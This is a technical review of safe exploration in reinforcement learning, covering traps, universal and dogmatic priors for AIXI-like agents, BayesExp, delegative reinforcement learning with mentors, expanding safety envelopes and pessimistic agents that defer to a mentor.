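Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. On most steps it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs, and on the rest it defers to the mentor. It is more likely to defer the more it expects watching the mentor to change its beliefs about the environment or the mentor's policy. Its prior has finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. If the agent's planning horizon is bounded, its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. Because the mentor does the exploring, exploration is as safe as the mentor, but Mentee can still enter a trap on one of its own steps if it generalizes badly.

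They tested Mentee in a 10-by-10 grid with walls, traps and reward dispensers. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell had a 20 percent chance of holding a trap, and an agent that entered one received −30 at every step from then on. The mentor was weak. It knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. The other agents were Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq. All used a discount factor of 0.99 and planned six steps ahead.

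Over 20 runs, Mentee earned a higher average reward than its mentor and the three asymptotically optimal agents. Cohen and colleagues show the rewards in a graph but don't list final scores. Mentee deferred to its mentor on 6.7 percent (±2.5 points) of steps. The asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps, which is unsurprising because an agent that enters ten unfamiliar cells, each with a 20 percent risk of a trap, has only an 11 percent chance of avoiding every trap.

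The agents that failed had traps in their priors. Every agent started with equal weights on the four possible contents of a cell, so each gave a trap a weight of 0.25, slightly more than the true 0.2. The failed agents' exploration rules overrode this reasonable prior. The comparison with Mentee is somewhat unfair because only Mentee had a mentor who knew where the traps were. The experiment also lacked a plain Bayesian agent that explores only when it expects a benefit, so it doesn't show how much of Mentee's advantage came from the mentor and how much from not exploring recklessly.

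### What a designer gains by excluding traps

The main benefit of leaving catastrophes out of the prior is strong guarantees. In communicating environments, *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) gives an optimistic algorithm whose regret matches Jaksch and colleagues' lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

Guarantees without this assumption exist but are much weaker. Plaut and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent with a mentor can have an average regret and a rate of asking for help that both approach zero over time, even with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. The agent must be able to apply what it learns in one state to similar ones, and they measure its regret against the mentor, who may not be optimal. Their regret bound grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of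 dimensions along which states differ. With n = 10, halving the average regret that the bound allows takes about 4 million times as many steps, compared with about four times as many when regret grows with the square root of T.

Leaving catastrophes out of the prior also reduces computation. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that even deciding whether a policy with a given chance of safe return exists is NP-hard in general. Their approximate method is tractable but slower than unsafe exploration. On the Mars map, it took 4.6 to 10.9 seconds to plan each step, compared with 1.6 seconds for unsafe exploration.

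Zero is the correct weight in some domains. Fruit and colleagues list Atari games and standard control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, which all restart after each attempt. Designers can also remove the possibility of catastrophe from an environment. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents who keep a child's surroundings safe enough that exploring may break an arm but not a neck. A factory owner could do the same by disconnecting the dangerous switches before the robot arrives. Zero weight becomes a problem when the agent leaves such a place. Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet new situations once deployed, whatever it learned in a laboratory where every error was recoverable.

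### Recognizing when exclusion is unsafe

A designer can miss a trap even when it appears in the test data. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps, but on each trip there is a 1 percent chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. A designer who tests single trips, starting each with a working robot, measures about 89 points for the direct route and 80 for the safe one. In deployment, the same robot has to survive every trip, so by the 23rd trip the direct route has the lower expected total. After 300 trips on the direct route, the robot has only a 5 percent chance of having survived.

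Moldovan and Abbeel offer a more direct check, which is how likely the agent would be to get home if it were recalled at a random moment. The designer should look for a single return policy that works with high probability across all the hypotheses. A different way home under each hypothesis isn't enough. If the exit is on the left in one world and on the right in another, an agent that doesn't know which world it is in may go the wrong way.

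Averaging the hypotheses into one model before doing this check makes risky actions look safer than they are. Suppose a door on the way back is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt to open it succeeds half the time, so an agent that keeps trying always gets through eventually. But the agent actually has a 50 percent chance of never getting home. On Mars, a rover that used an averaged model with a 98 percent safety requirement did as badly as one with no safety requirement.

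A list of forbidden states or actions may not be enough either, because safety can depend on how often the agent does something. Crossing a weak bridge once may be an acceptable risk, but crossing it every day is not.

The designer should also compare the time recovery takes with the length of the deployment. If the factory would take two years to rebuild after a fire and the robot will run for only one, the fire is effectively a trap, even though the environment is technically ergodic. If safety depends on a reset, the designer also needs to know what the reset restores. Restarting a simulation restores everything in it, but if a fire burns both a robot and the house next door, replacing the robot leaves the house in ruins.

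## Weighting catastrophes that experience cannot refute

A designer who worries about leaving out real traps can give some weight to every world that a computer could simulate. No computable trap then has zero weight, so the agent can't be reckless merely because its designer forgot one. But the designer still has to choose the weights, and experience never corrects the weight of a danger the agent doesn't test. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a bad choice of weights can make such an agent follow any rule a computer can carry out, to avoid a supposed catastrophe.

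### Universal priors and AIXI

A computer program describes a world if it takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. A universal prior gives positive weight to every world that some program can describe. The usual version favors simple worlds by giving each world a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A world that takes 10 more bits to describe than another gets about a thousandth of its weight.

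AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the Bayes-optimal agent with such a prior. No computer can run it exactly, but theorists use it to model an ideal learner with unlimited computing power.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Theorists fix the language by choosing a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. Adding the rule that all rewards stop when the robot presses a certain switch might take 200 bits in one language but only a two-bit command in another. Both languages define a universal prior, but the second would give the world with that switch far more weight.

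### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter construct their bad prior as follows.

1. Choose any computable policy. For the factory robot, it could be "run the first production line and never touch the switch".
2. Take any universal prior. The weighted average of all its worlds, written ξ, is the robot's ordinary view of how things work.
3. Build a feared world, ν. As long as the robot follows the policy, ν produces every observation and reward with the same probability as ξ. If the robot ever deviates, it gets a reward of zero from then on.
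4. Make a new prior that puts a weight of 1/2 on ν and ε/2 on ξ, where ε is a small positive number. Every computable world still has some weight, so the new prior is also universal.

With ε = 0.01, the feared world has weight 0.5 and the ordinary view has weight 0.005. These sum to less than 1, which the definition allows. The feared world's share of the total is 0.5/0.505, or about 0.990, and the ordinary view's share is about 0.0099.

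While the robot obeys, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it sees, so the feared world's share is still 0.990 after a million days. The robot does keep learning about machines, deliveries and everything else it meets while following the policy.

Now suppose it considers pressing the switch. In the feared world, pressing is worth 0. On the ordinary view, it is worth at most 1, the highest possible value. Its average value is therefore at most

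0.990 × 0 + 0.0099 × 1 = 0.0099.

Obeying has the same value V in both cases, so its average value is also V. The robot obeys whenever V is above 0.01, and would consider pressing the switch only if obeying would earn it almost nothing. Even if pressing were certain, on the ordinary view, to raise earnings from 0.02 to 1 a day, the robot would leave the switch alone. Leike and Hutter call the prior dogmatic because the fear of "hell" makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology.

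If the switch is harmless, pressing it once would refute the feared world ν, which gives zero probability to any reward after a deviation. The robot keeps its belief in ν only because it never presses the switch.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis about a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, reproduces the effect in a grid of squares. The prior gives a high probability, though less than 1, to the squares next to the agent being traps. The agent would lose 5 points per step forever in a trap but loses only 1 per step by waiting, so it never moves, even though the grid contains no traps.

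The thesis's standard grid has a dispenser that gives 100 points with probability 0.75. Ignoring the walk there, an agent sure of reaching it would gain 76 points per step and risk losing 4, so it should stay put only if it put more than 95 percent weight on a trap. But most of the agents in the thesis plan only six steps ahead. If no dispenser is that close, the agent expects to gain nothing by moving, and any weight on a trap is enough to stop it. Planning so few steps ahead may therefore explain some of the paralysis.

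### What the construction implies for AIXI

One corollary is that AIXI can imitate any computable policy. For any such policy and any chosen margin, there is a universal prior that keeps AIXI's value within that margin of the policy's in every environment. In the proof, the prior makes the agent follow the policy for enough steps that discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible. If the agent has a finite lifetime, every deterministic policy, computable or not, is the only optimal one under some universal prior.

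Knowing that an agent is Bayes-optimal with a universal prior therefore gives almost no information about how it will behave. For example, an agent might have to predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. A dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that is right on every third bit and wrong on the others. It then earns an average of 1/3 per bit, while random guessing would earn 1/2.

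The same problem affects Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's value over all computable environments using universal weights. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same weights as the measure. If it uses a dogmatic prior instead, its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. For some choices of the measure's weights, doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can.

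Leike and Hutter describe a second bad prior, the indifference prior, for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. In the simplest case, with two possible actions, each program begins with m extra bits, one for each step, that determine whether the world receives the agent's action or the opposite one. All combinations of these bits are equally likely, so the agent expects the same results whatever it does. Every policy is therefore optimal, and the agent's behavior depends only on how it breaks ties.

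### Why prediction recovers from a bad prior and action does not

The choice of language matters much less when a universal prior is used only for prediction. A compiler can translate programs from one language to another, so switching languages lengthens the shortest program for anything by at most the length of the compiler, a result called the invariance theorem. The number of wrong predictions on a computable sequence of bits is at most a fixed multiple of the length of its shortest program, so a bad language adds only a limited number of mistakes.

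The result holds because a predictor observes the next bit regardless of what it predicted. A false hypothesis that starts with too much weight eventually makes a wrong prediction and loses weight. An agent that acts observes only the results of its own actions, so its predictions are guaranteed to become accurate only for the policy it follows. Leike and Hutter conclude that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI.

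By their figures, programs written for the ordinary machine need at most 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one when ε = 0.01. Those extra bits would cause a predictor to make at most a few more mistakes, but they can keep the robot away from a harmless switch forever, because the robot would have to press the switch to discover its mistake.

We therefore can't judge an agent's prior by its record of predictions. The dogmatic robot may have forecast the factory's output perfectly for years, but a robot with the ordinary prior would have done the same if it had followed the same policy.

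### Whether such a prior is contrived

The obvious objection is that nobody would choose this prior, because it singles out one policy and penalizes every departure from it. Leike and Hutter say that the machines behind their bad priors should count as unnatural, but it is hard to define "natural" in a way that excludes them. They mention an attempt by Markus Müller, who assigned machines probabilities based on how easily they simulate one another and looked for a stable distribution, but no such distribution exists.

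Another possible test would require short compilers to and from some reference machine. This would exclude the indifference prior for an agent with a long life, since the bound on its compiler grows to m bits. It would be much less effective against the dogmatic prior, because the compiler in one direction needs only the 7 bits already mentioned. The length of the other compiler depends mostly on the policy, and "do nothing" is a very short program. Leike and Hutter add that the test only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine.

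The proof also gives the catastrophic hypothesis far more weight than most cases need. Since deviating has value zero in the feared world, the break-even weight is 1 − v/u, where v is the value of obeying and u is the value of deviating on the ordinary view.

The theorem has to cover an agent that gets barely more than 0.01 by obeying and could get 1 by deviating. Stopping that agent from deviating takes a weight of about 99 percent on the catastrophic hypothesis. If the robot already gets 0.5 by obeying, a weight of 50 percent stops it from pursuing even the best possible alternative. Smaller improvements take less weight to prevent, about 17 percent for an improvement to 0.6 and 2 percent for an improvement to 0.51.

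An ordinary language would probably not give a feared world even 2 percent by accident. If it takes 20 bits to add the rule that pressing the switch ends all rewards, the feared version of a world starts with about a millionth of the weight of the plain version. A rule by which pressing brings the maximum reward forever should take about as many bits, and its promise partly offsets the threat. If both have weight w, together they change the value of pressing by

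w × (1 − v) − w × v = w × (1 − 2v).

At v = 0.5, the possible gain and loss from pressing cancel. At v = 0.9 and w = 0.01, pressing loses 0.008, which deters the robot only from small improvements. An even-handed prior should therefore make an agent mildly dogmatic when it is doing well and somewhat adventurous when it is doing badly.

The balance disappears if the designer adds disasters worth −L without adding equally large prizes. With L = 100 and v = 0.9, a weight of one in ten thousand on each rule lowers the value of pressing by about 0.01. A lopsided reward scale thus seems a likelier source of accidental dogmatism than a strange choice of Turing machine. Outsiders can also cause the fear by describing dangers the agent can't check. Some designers propose using the same construction deliberately to keep an agent close to a trusted policy.

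Leaving traps out of the prior prevents some dogmatism, but not all of it. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, discusses agents whose priors contain only ergodic environments with finitely many states. Such an agent, if Bayes-optimal, eventually acts optimally when its planning horizon keeps growing. If the horizon stays bounded, a prior much like the dogmatic one can still keep the agent on a suboptimal policy. This makes sense because a setback that takes longer to repair than the planning horizon affects the agent's decisions much as a permanent one would.

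### Agents that stop exploring without a rigged prior

Laurent Orseau had already shown in 2010 that AIXI can fail to find the best policy. The designer can't prevent this by choosing different weights, because every Bayes-optimal agent whose prior covers all computable environments does permanently worse than it could in at least one of them. The proof in Leike's thesis goes roughly as follows.

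1. Imagine a world where staying home pays 1/2 every day. The agent can also go on an expedition, which pays nothing for almost the whole future it cares about. The later it leaves, the longer the expedition lasts, so the value of leaving on day t is at most 1/t.
2. Suppose the agent kept going on expeditions forever. Its forecasts of its own rewards would become accurate, so on late departures it would expect a value close to zero.
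3. This world is deterministic, so while the agent is in it, the world's weight never falls below its starting weight w. By the agent's own beliefs, staying home is therefore always worth at least w/2.
4. Eventually w/2 is more than the agent expects from leaving, so after some date it never leaves again.
5. Now consider a second world that is identical up to that date, but in which leaving afterward pays 1 a day. The agent stays home and loses 1/2 a day forever.

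Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The agent doesn't need to expect a catastrophe to stop exploring, since the reward it expects to lose by exploring is enough to stop it. In the example from Cohen and colleagues, the agent that gives up after its second failed try is a simple case. The theorem guarantees only that such a world exists, and a world that changes right after the agent stops exploring is rather artificial. Still, no choice of weights makes an agent explore enough in every computable world.

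Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested approximations of these agents. They gave the agents uniform priors and ran each one 50 times in a 10-by-10 maze with one reward dispenser. The Bayesian agent had mostly stopped exploring by about step 150. In a larger maze, it settled for a poor dispenser and never found a better one. These mazes contained no traps, so the agent stopped exploring even though its prior included no catastrophe.

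This is weaker evidence about the ideal agent than it looks, because the agents again planned only six steps ahead. *AIXIjs* also reports that two agents that ignore reward and look for improbable observations earned more reward than the Bayesian agent. The thesis calls this an enigma, on the grounds that the Bayesian agent should do at least as well as any agent with the same prior. But that holds for the average over all the worlds in the prior, and the simulations used a single maze, so part of the explanation may be that this maze happened to suit the other two agents.

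*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the problem to groups of agents. It proves that in any environment with several agents, whatever deterministic policies they follow, each agent can hold beliefs under which its policy is its best response and which its observations will never contradict. A group could therefore stay in a bad arrangement indefinitely, with every member convinced that changing course would be disastrous.

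The paper contrasts this with repeated games in which the players know the payoffs and see all the moves. Conventional agents treat their own choices as separate from the world. If such agents' beliefs fit everything they observe in these games, their play matches that of some Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. This guarantee fails when agents are uncertain about rewards, because they can believe anything about the rewards of actions they never take. This suggests that designers may reduce dogmatism more by giving agents reliable information about the payoffs of untried actions than by giving them more experience of the usual ones.

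### Adding exploration, and what it costs

The standard reply is that a dogmatic agent needs to explore more than would be optimal given its beliefs. BayesExp does this by lowering its threshold for exploration over time, whatever universal machine the designer chose. Suppose the robot gives the feared world a weight of 0.99. Pressing the switch would practically settle whether the fear is justified, so the robot expects to gain about 0.08 bits of information from it. That figure stays the same while the robot obeys, but the threshold keeps falling toward zero, so the robot eventually presses the switch. With a weight of 0.999999, the expected gain would be only about 0.00002 bits, and the robot would press later but still press.

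If the switch is harmless, pressing it permanently frees the robot of its false belief. But the robot presses it while believing there is a 99 percent chance of permanent ruin, and it would press it even if that belief were correct. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that BayesExp must take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. In his thesis, Leike concludes, in wording suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord, that an agent either gets caught in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues later proved a more general theorem about this.

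Exploration takes a long time even when nothing goes wrong. A reward may come only after many steps without one, so to be sure of eventually acting optimally, the agent has to keep exploring for an entire planning horizon at a time. With a discount factor of 0.999, each of these periods lasts about 4,600 days.

Thompson sampling also overcomes dogmatic beliefs in the long run, but in the mazes of Aslanides and colleagues it generally earned less reward than the plain Bayesian agent. It repeatedly picked a possible location for the dispenser, went there and waited, and it couldn't plan a route to locations more than six steps away. The gap narrowed when both agents had the same computing time instead of the same number of simulated futures, because Thompson sampling plans for only one hypothesis at a time.

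*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* considers it an open problem how an agent can overcome dogmatic beliefs and still explore safely.

More exploration can't separate unfounded fears from justified ones either. A weight of 0.99 might come from a peculiar choice of programming language or from an engineer who has seen the wiring, and an agent whose exploration rule depends only on the weights will press the switch in both cases.

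## Restricting which catastrophes the prior admits

An agent that gives catastrophes no weight is reckless, and one that gives some weight to every computable catastrophe can be paralyzed. Several proposals are attempts to avoid both problems with a prior that admits some catastrophe hypotheses and excludes others by a general rule.

### Worlds that look alike until it is too late

No rule for restricting the prior can always work. In one of Kosoy's two mirrored worlds, action a earns 1 forever and action b leads to a trap that earns 0. In the other world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that commits to a with probability q and to b otherwise has an expected value of q in the first world and 1 − q in the second, so it gets no more than 1/2 in at least one of them. The prior only determines which world the agent does well in. Adding or removing hypotheses doesn't help, because the only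 evidence that distinguishes the two worlds arrives after the choice.

Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They sort solutions by whether they assume that the agent can recover from every error, that it knows enough beforehand to avoid disaster, or that it can get help. Restricting the prior gives the agent knowledge beforehand, so it works only to the extent that this knowledge is accurate.

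The problem disappears if the agent can safely observe some difference between the worlds. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doven and colleagues, 2025) describes a player whose 52-card deck has one card missing. The player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as they like, but has only one chance to name the missing card. A player who waits until 51 different cards have appeared wins with probability 1. If the deck instead has one duplicate card, the player can never be certain which it is, but can get as close to certainty as they like by counting how often each card appears over more looks.

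In games like these, the exact prior weights hardly matter. Bordais and Raskin (2026) prove in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* that an agent can get arbitrarily close to certain success on average over its prior if and only if it can do so in every world in the support. If the smallest weight is 0.01, for example, an average success rate of 99.99 percent guarantees at least 99 percent in each world. The weights matter again when gathering evidence is risky. In one version of their card game, each request for another card carries some chance that the player must guess at once, so the player can't count on collecting enough evidence.

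### Delegative reinforcement learning

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the safe observation is the mentor's behavior. Each hypothesis pairs an environment with the policy the mentor follows in it. The prior admits only pairs in which the mentor never enters a trap and, in every state, takes an optimal action with more than some minimum probability ε. If pressing a switch is ruinous in one world and the only optimal action in another, the mentor must behave differently in the two, so the agent can tell them apart by watching the mentor.

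Suppose the factory robot gives equal weight to two hypotheses. Under the first, the switch is harmless and the mentor presses it on 10 percent of days. Under the second, the switch starts a fire and the mentor never presses it. The robot delegates to the mentor, and a single press would refute the fire hypothesis. Each day without a press multiplies the odds that the switch is harmless by 0.9, so after 44 such days the robot gives the harmless hypothesis less than 1 percent weight. If the switch is harmless, the chance of 44 days without a press is only about 1 percent.

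The full algorithm works as follows.

1. The agent starts with equal weights on N hypotheses and divides time into intervals.
2. At the start of each interval, it draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to the current weights, and adopts the best policy for it.
3. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses that remain. If the mentor would never take this action under one of them, the agent delegates.
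4. It updates the weights on what it observes, including the mentor's choices, and drops every hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold η.

The agent needs the mentor less and less because each delegation is expected to yield a minimum amount of information, and the total information to be learned about which of N hypotheses is true is limited. With ten hypotheses, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, Kosoy's formula limits the expected number of delegations to about 6,100, provided the agent doesn't drop the true hypothesis.

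The bound on regret, as a share of the maximum reward, shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), so a planning horizon 10,000 times longer makes it ten times smaller. Over that longer horizon, the agent delegates about ten times as many steps in total, but the fraction of steps it delegates falls to about a thousandth of what it was. If the number of hypotheses, N, doubles, the horizon must be about 64 times as long to keep the same bound. The designer has to choose the horizon in advance because the agent's settings depend on it.

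Without the threshold, a fire hypothesis with a weight of one in a billion could make the robot delegate indefinitely. With it, the agent sometimes drops the true hypothesis, with probability at most η(N − 1), or 9 percent for ten hypotheses and η = 0.01. The threshold also ignores how severe a catastrophe would be. In the earlier switch example with L = 100, a weight of 0.4 percent on the fire was enough to make pressing the switch a bad choice, but an agent with a threshold of 1 percent would already have dropped the fire hypothesis. A designer should therefore set η well below the break-even weight for the worst catastrophe on the list.

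### Mentors who may enter traps

An earlier version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allows the mentor to be only softly rational. Such a mentor may take any action, but the probability of each action falls exponentially with the value it loses, at a rate set by a parameter β. The agent delegates if every action it could take itself has an expected loss above β⁻¹t^(−1/3), where t is the number of steps in the planning horizon.

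A commenter explains where the exponent comes from. If the limit on expected loss is β⁻¹t^(−1/x), the agent's own choices lose up to β⁻¹t^(1−1/x) over about t steps. The agent also delegates on about t^(2/x) steps, each of which loses about β⁻¹ because the mentor is imperfect. The two losses grow at the same rate when x = 3, and their total goes to zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

Another commenter objected that a softly rational mentor takes every action with positive probability, including actions that lead to traps, so an agent that relies on the mentor will sometimes enter one. Kosoy agreed that this can happen, but replied that its probability goes to zero as the horizon grows, because the theorem requires the mentor to be more careful when there is more to lose. In her example, one action leads to a trap, a second earns nothing and a third earns 1 each time. With t = 1,000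 and β = 100, right at the boundary of what the theorem requires, the mentor enters the trap with a probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰. But the mentor prefers the third action to the second by only about 1.1 to 1, so on its own it earns little more than half the possible reward. With a somewhat larger β, the agent can detect this preference and then take the third action every time.

The reply is sound as a defense of the theorem, but it requires a very reliable mentor. A human supervisor's mistakes don't become exponentially rarer just because the agent plans further ahead. Suppose the mentor makes a fatal mistake on one delegated step in 10,000. If the agent delegates on t^(2/3) steps, the chance of a fatal mistake is about 1 percent at t = 1,000 and 63 percent at t = 1,000,000.

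*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) replaces soft rationality with the condition that the mentor avoids traps entirely and has some chance of acting nearly optimally. She calls this condition unrealistic for humans, even in a version that allows for corruption, where the mentor's advice and the reward signal can become unreliable. The condition also doesn't suit an agent meant to prevent catastrophes, because the mentor must already be able to avoid them all. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2019) mentions a variant in which the agent can mitigate catastrophes that the mentor could not.

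Michael Cohen commented that the 2017 result seems to apply only to ergodic environments, because one step of the proof discards states that the agent can't reach. This objection seems mistaken, because the proof still allows every trap that the agent could enter from its starting state, and an ergodic environment has no traps.

### When the mentor or the world is not on the list

Kosoy's guarantee covers only the pairs of environment and mentor in the prior, and an error about the mentor can make the robot either reckless or paralyzed. If the mentor presses a dangerous switch out of ignorance, the robot takes this as proof that the switch is safe. If the mentor never presses a harmless switch, perhaps out of habit, then after 44 days the robot in the example drops the hypothesis that the switch is harmless, and it never presses the switch either.

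The robot may also observe something that every remaining hypothesis rules out. Kosoy lets the algorithm do anything then, such as return to equal weights, because such an observation can happen only after the agent has dropped the true hypothesis. A designer who doubts that the list of hypotheses is complete would do better to have the robot hand over to the mentor and call an engineer.

In Aryal and colleagues' slot-machine experiment, the agent that gave the risky world too little weight apparently kept pulling the dangerous arm until its first big loss, which shifted all the weight to the risky world. An agent that had excluded the risky world from its prior could not have made that update. Drawing hypotheses at random, as Kosoy's agent does, barely lowered the catastrophe rate, though these agents had no mentor.

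Plaut and colleagues, whose agents rely on similarity between situations, object that a finite list of possible worlds is unrealistic in many settings. But such a list allows Kosoy's agent to do much better than its mentor, as the three-action example shows.

### The expanding safety envelope

Kosoy has also sketched a method that doesn't need a mentor, which she calls an "expanding safety envelope". For each hypothesis, the designer marks a set of actions as safe. In every state, this set must include at least one action that is optimal under that hypothesis. The agent explores at random, only among actions marked safe under every remaining hypothesis. If what it learns rules out some hypotheses, the envelope may grow to include new actions, which the agent then explores too.

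Suppose the robot has four actions and three hypotheses about the factory's wiring.

| Hypothesis | Run first line | Open panel | Press test button | Press switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sound | Safe, earns 0.5 | Safe, shows a fuse | Safe, lamp lights | Safe, earns 1 a day from then on |
| Bad switch | Safe, earns 0.5 | Safe, shows a fuse | Safe, lamp stays dark | Fire |
| Bad wiring | Safe, earns 0.5 | Safe, shows no fuse | Fire | Fire |

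At first, the envelope contains only running the first line and opening the panel. If the robot opens the panel and finds no fuse, the wiring is bad, and it keeps running the first line, which is the best it can do. If it finds a fuse, "bad wiring" is refuted and the envelope expands to include pressing the test button. If the lamp lights, only "all sound" remains, and the robot can press the switch. If the lamp stays dark, the robot leaves the switch alone. It finds the best policy in all three worlds and never risks a fire, whatever the prior weights are.

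If the panel looks the same under all three hypotheses, the envelope never grows, and the robot earns 0.5 a day forever, even if "bad wiring" has a weight of one in a million. Kosoy therefore asks whether a designer could find the set of hypotheses with the greatest total weight for which the method works, and discard the rest.

With weights of 0.6 on "all sound", 0.3 on "bad switch" and 0.1 on "bad wiring", that set consists of the first two. The robot presses the test button and acts on the lamp. Under the original prior, the expected value of doing this is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75 a day if a fire only reduces earnings to zero, compared with 0.5 for staying with the first line. But if a fire costs 100 a day, the expected value is 0.75 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.25. Choosing the heaviest set is therefore a poor rule when catastrophes differ greatly in severity, and a designer should compare the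 sets by expected value instead.

If the true world is outside the prior's support, actions the agent treats as safe can be dangerous. Suppose that opening the panel causes a short circuit, which none of the three hypotheses allows for. Because the robot explores at random among supposedly safe actions, it will almost certainly open the panel eventually. Kosoy suggests that an agent whose assumptions turn out to be wrong should at least try to avoid further traps, but she leaves open how to guarantee this.

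### The cost of computing a careful plan

Computing the Bayes-optimal policy, which weighs every trap and every safe check at once, is NP-hard when there are traps. Checking whether a given prior allows an agent to learn safely is also NP-hard in general. The safety envelope avoids this difficulty because an efficient algorithm can work out which actions the agent will end up exploring and whether it will run out of safe ones.

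Finding one strategy for several possible worlds is similarly hard. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that deciding whether a strategy can achieve near-certain success in all of them is PSPACE-complete, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP. For any fixed number of worlds, an algorithm can decide this in polynomial time. When near-certain success isn't possible, approximating the best success rate an agent can guarantee is NP-hard even with two worlds.

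Kosoy speculated that finding the heaviest workable set of hypotheses might be related to the Unique Games Conjecture. OpenAI released a proof of this conjecture in October 2026, with a certificate for the proof checker Lean. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the result makes many optimization problems NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than a standard method, semidefinite programming, does. If choosing hypotheses were such a problem, designers could efficiently find a set that was roughly the heaviest, but not reliably the heaviest one. Kosoy's link remains speculative until someone shows that the theorem applies to this problem. Even then, the difficulty would matter little for a short list, since three hypotheses have only eight subsets to try.

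### Admitting only testable catastrophes

A simpler rule would admit a catastrophe hypothesis only if some safe observation could distinguish it from a harmless rival. This would exclude the feared world in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior but keep the fire hypothesis if the robot could trace the wire behind the switch.

The rule should count any chain of observations in which each step is safe given the results of the earlier ones. In the table above, the only test for a bad switch is the test button, which isn't safe until the robot has ruled out bad wiring. If the designer applies the rule only once, at the start, it excludes "bad switch". The robot then opens the panel, finds a fuse, concludes that nothing is wrong and may press the switch without first using the test button.

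Even then, the rule would exclude real dangers, such as slow fires and melting ice sheets that give no sign until it is too late. Nuclear war is a less clear case. Nobody can safely test what a full-scale war would do, but people can learn a lot from smaller explosions, large fires and climate models. The rule would admit nuclear war, one of the best-founded fears of catastrophe, only if it counted such indirect evidence instead of requiring a direct test.

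Liaw and Plaut's example of entirely unfamiliar situations shows how large the loss can be. No safe observation there distinguishes the world where committing earns 1 from the world where it earns 1 − LT, so the rule would exclude the second world and the agent would commit every time. With L = 1 and T = 100, if the excluded world were the true one, the agent would lose 99 in each of 100 rounds, or 9,900 in total. Otherwise it would gain only 100. The rule also fails in Kosoy's mirrored worlds. Both contain a trap that no safe observation can reveal, so the rule excludes both and leaves the agent with no hypotheses.

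A milder rule would limit the total weight of untestable catastrophes instead of setting it to zero, so that a later warning sign could still raise that weight. The limit would have to depend on severity, since at a weight of 0.1 percent the robot would press the switch if L = 100 but not if L = 1,000.

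## Deliberate pessimism about unprecedented actions

A designer who wants to limit the weight of untestable catastrophes has to judge how severe each one would be. When nobody can list everything that might go wrong, a designer can do the opposite and build an agent that suspects almost any simple event it has never seen would be catastrophic. The agent gives this suspicion enough weight that it avoids causing such events. It would be paralyzed on its own, so a mentor does new things first.

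Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that plans for the worst among its likeliest hypotheses. Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent (April 2026) instead averages over hypotheses that include enormous losses. Both papers prove that the agent won't be the first to cause a catastrophe. The proofs require the catastrophe to be simple enough to describe, but the designer doesn't have to describe it.

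### Planning for the worst of the likeliest models

Cohen and Hutter's agent has a list of possible worlds and a list of policies the mentor might follow, each with a prior weight. The lists can be infinite, but they must include the true world and the mentor's real policy. At each step, the agent does the following.

1. It ranks the worlds by their current weights and takes them from the top until their total weight exceeds a number β between 0 and 1.
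2. It finds the value of each policy in the worst of these worlds, which is the policy's pessimistic value, and picks the policy for which this is highest.
3. It draws one world and one mentor policy at random, in proportion to their weights, and computes what the mentor would earn if both were correct.
4. It defers to the mentor if this figure exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount. It also defers if its pessimistic value is zero.

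Suppose the factory robot earns 0.5 a day and gives a weight of 0.90 to a world where the switch raises earnings to 0.9, 0.07 to a world where it starts a fire, and 0.03 to a world where it does nothing. Pressing is worth 0.825 a day on average, so a Bayes-optimal robot presses. With β = 0.85, the pessimistic robot considers only the first world and presses too. With β = 0.95, it also considers the fire, so the pessimistic value of pressing is zero and it leaves the switch alone. A hypothesis's weight affects only whether it enters the set of worlds the robot considers, so once the fire is in that set, it stops the robot whether its weight is 0.07 or 0.7.

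Now suppose the random amount in step 4 is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. If the robot draws the world where the switch is useful and the mentor would press it, the mentor would earn 0.9 and the robot would earn 0.5. The robot then defers with probability 0.4/2, or 20 percent. If the mentor presses the switch and there is no fire, the robot can press it too from then on.

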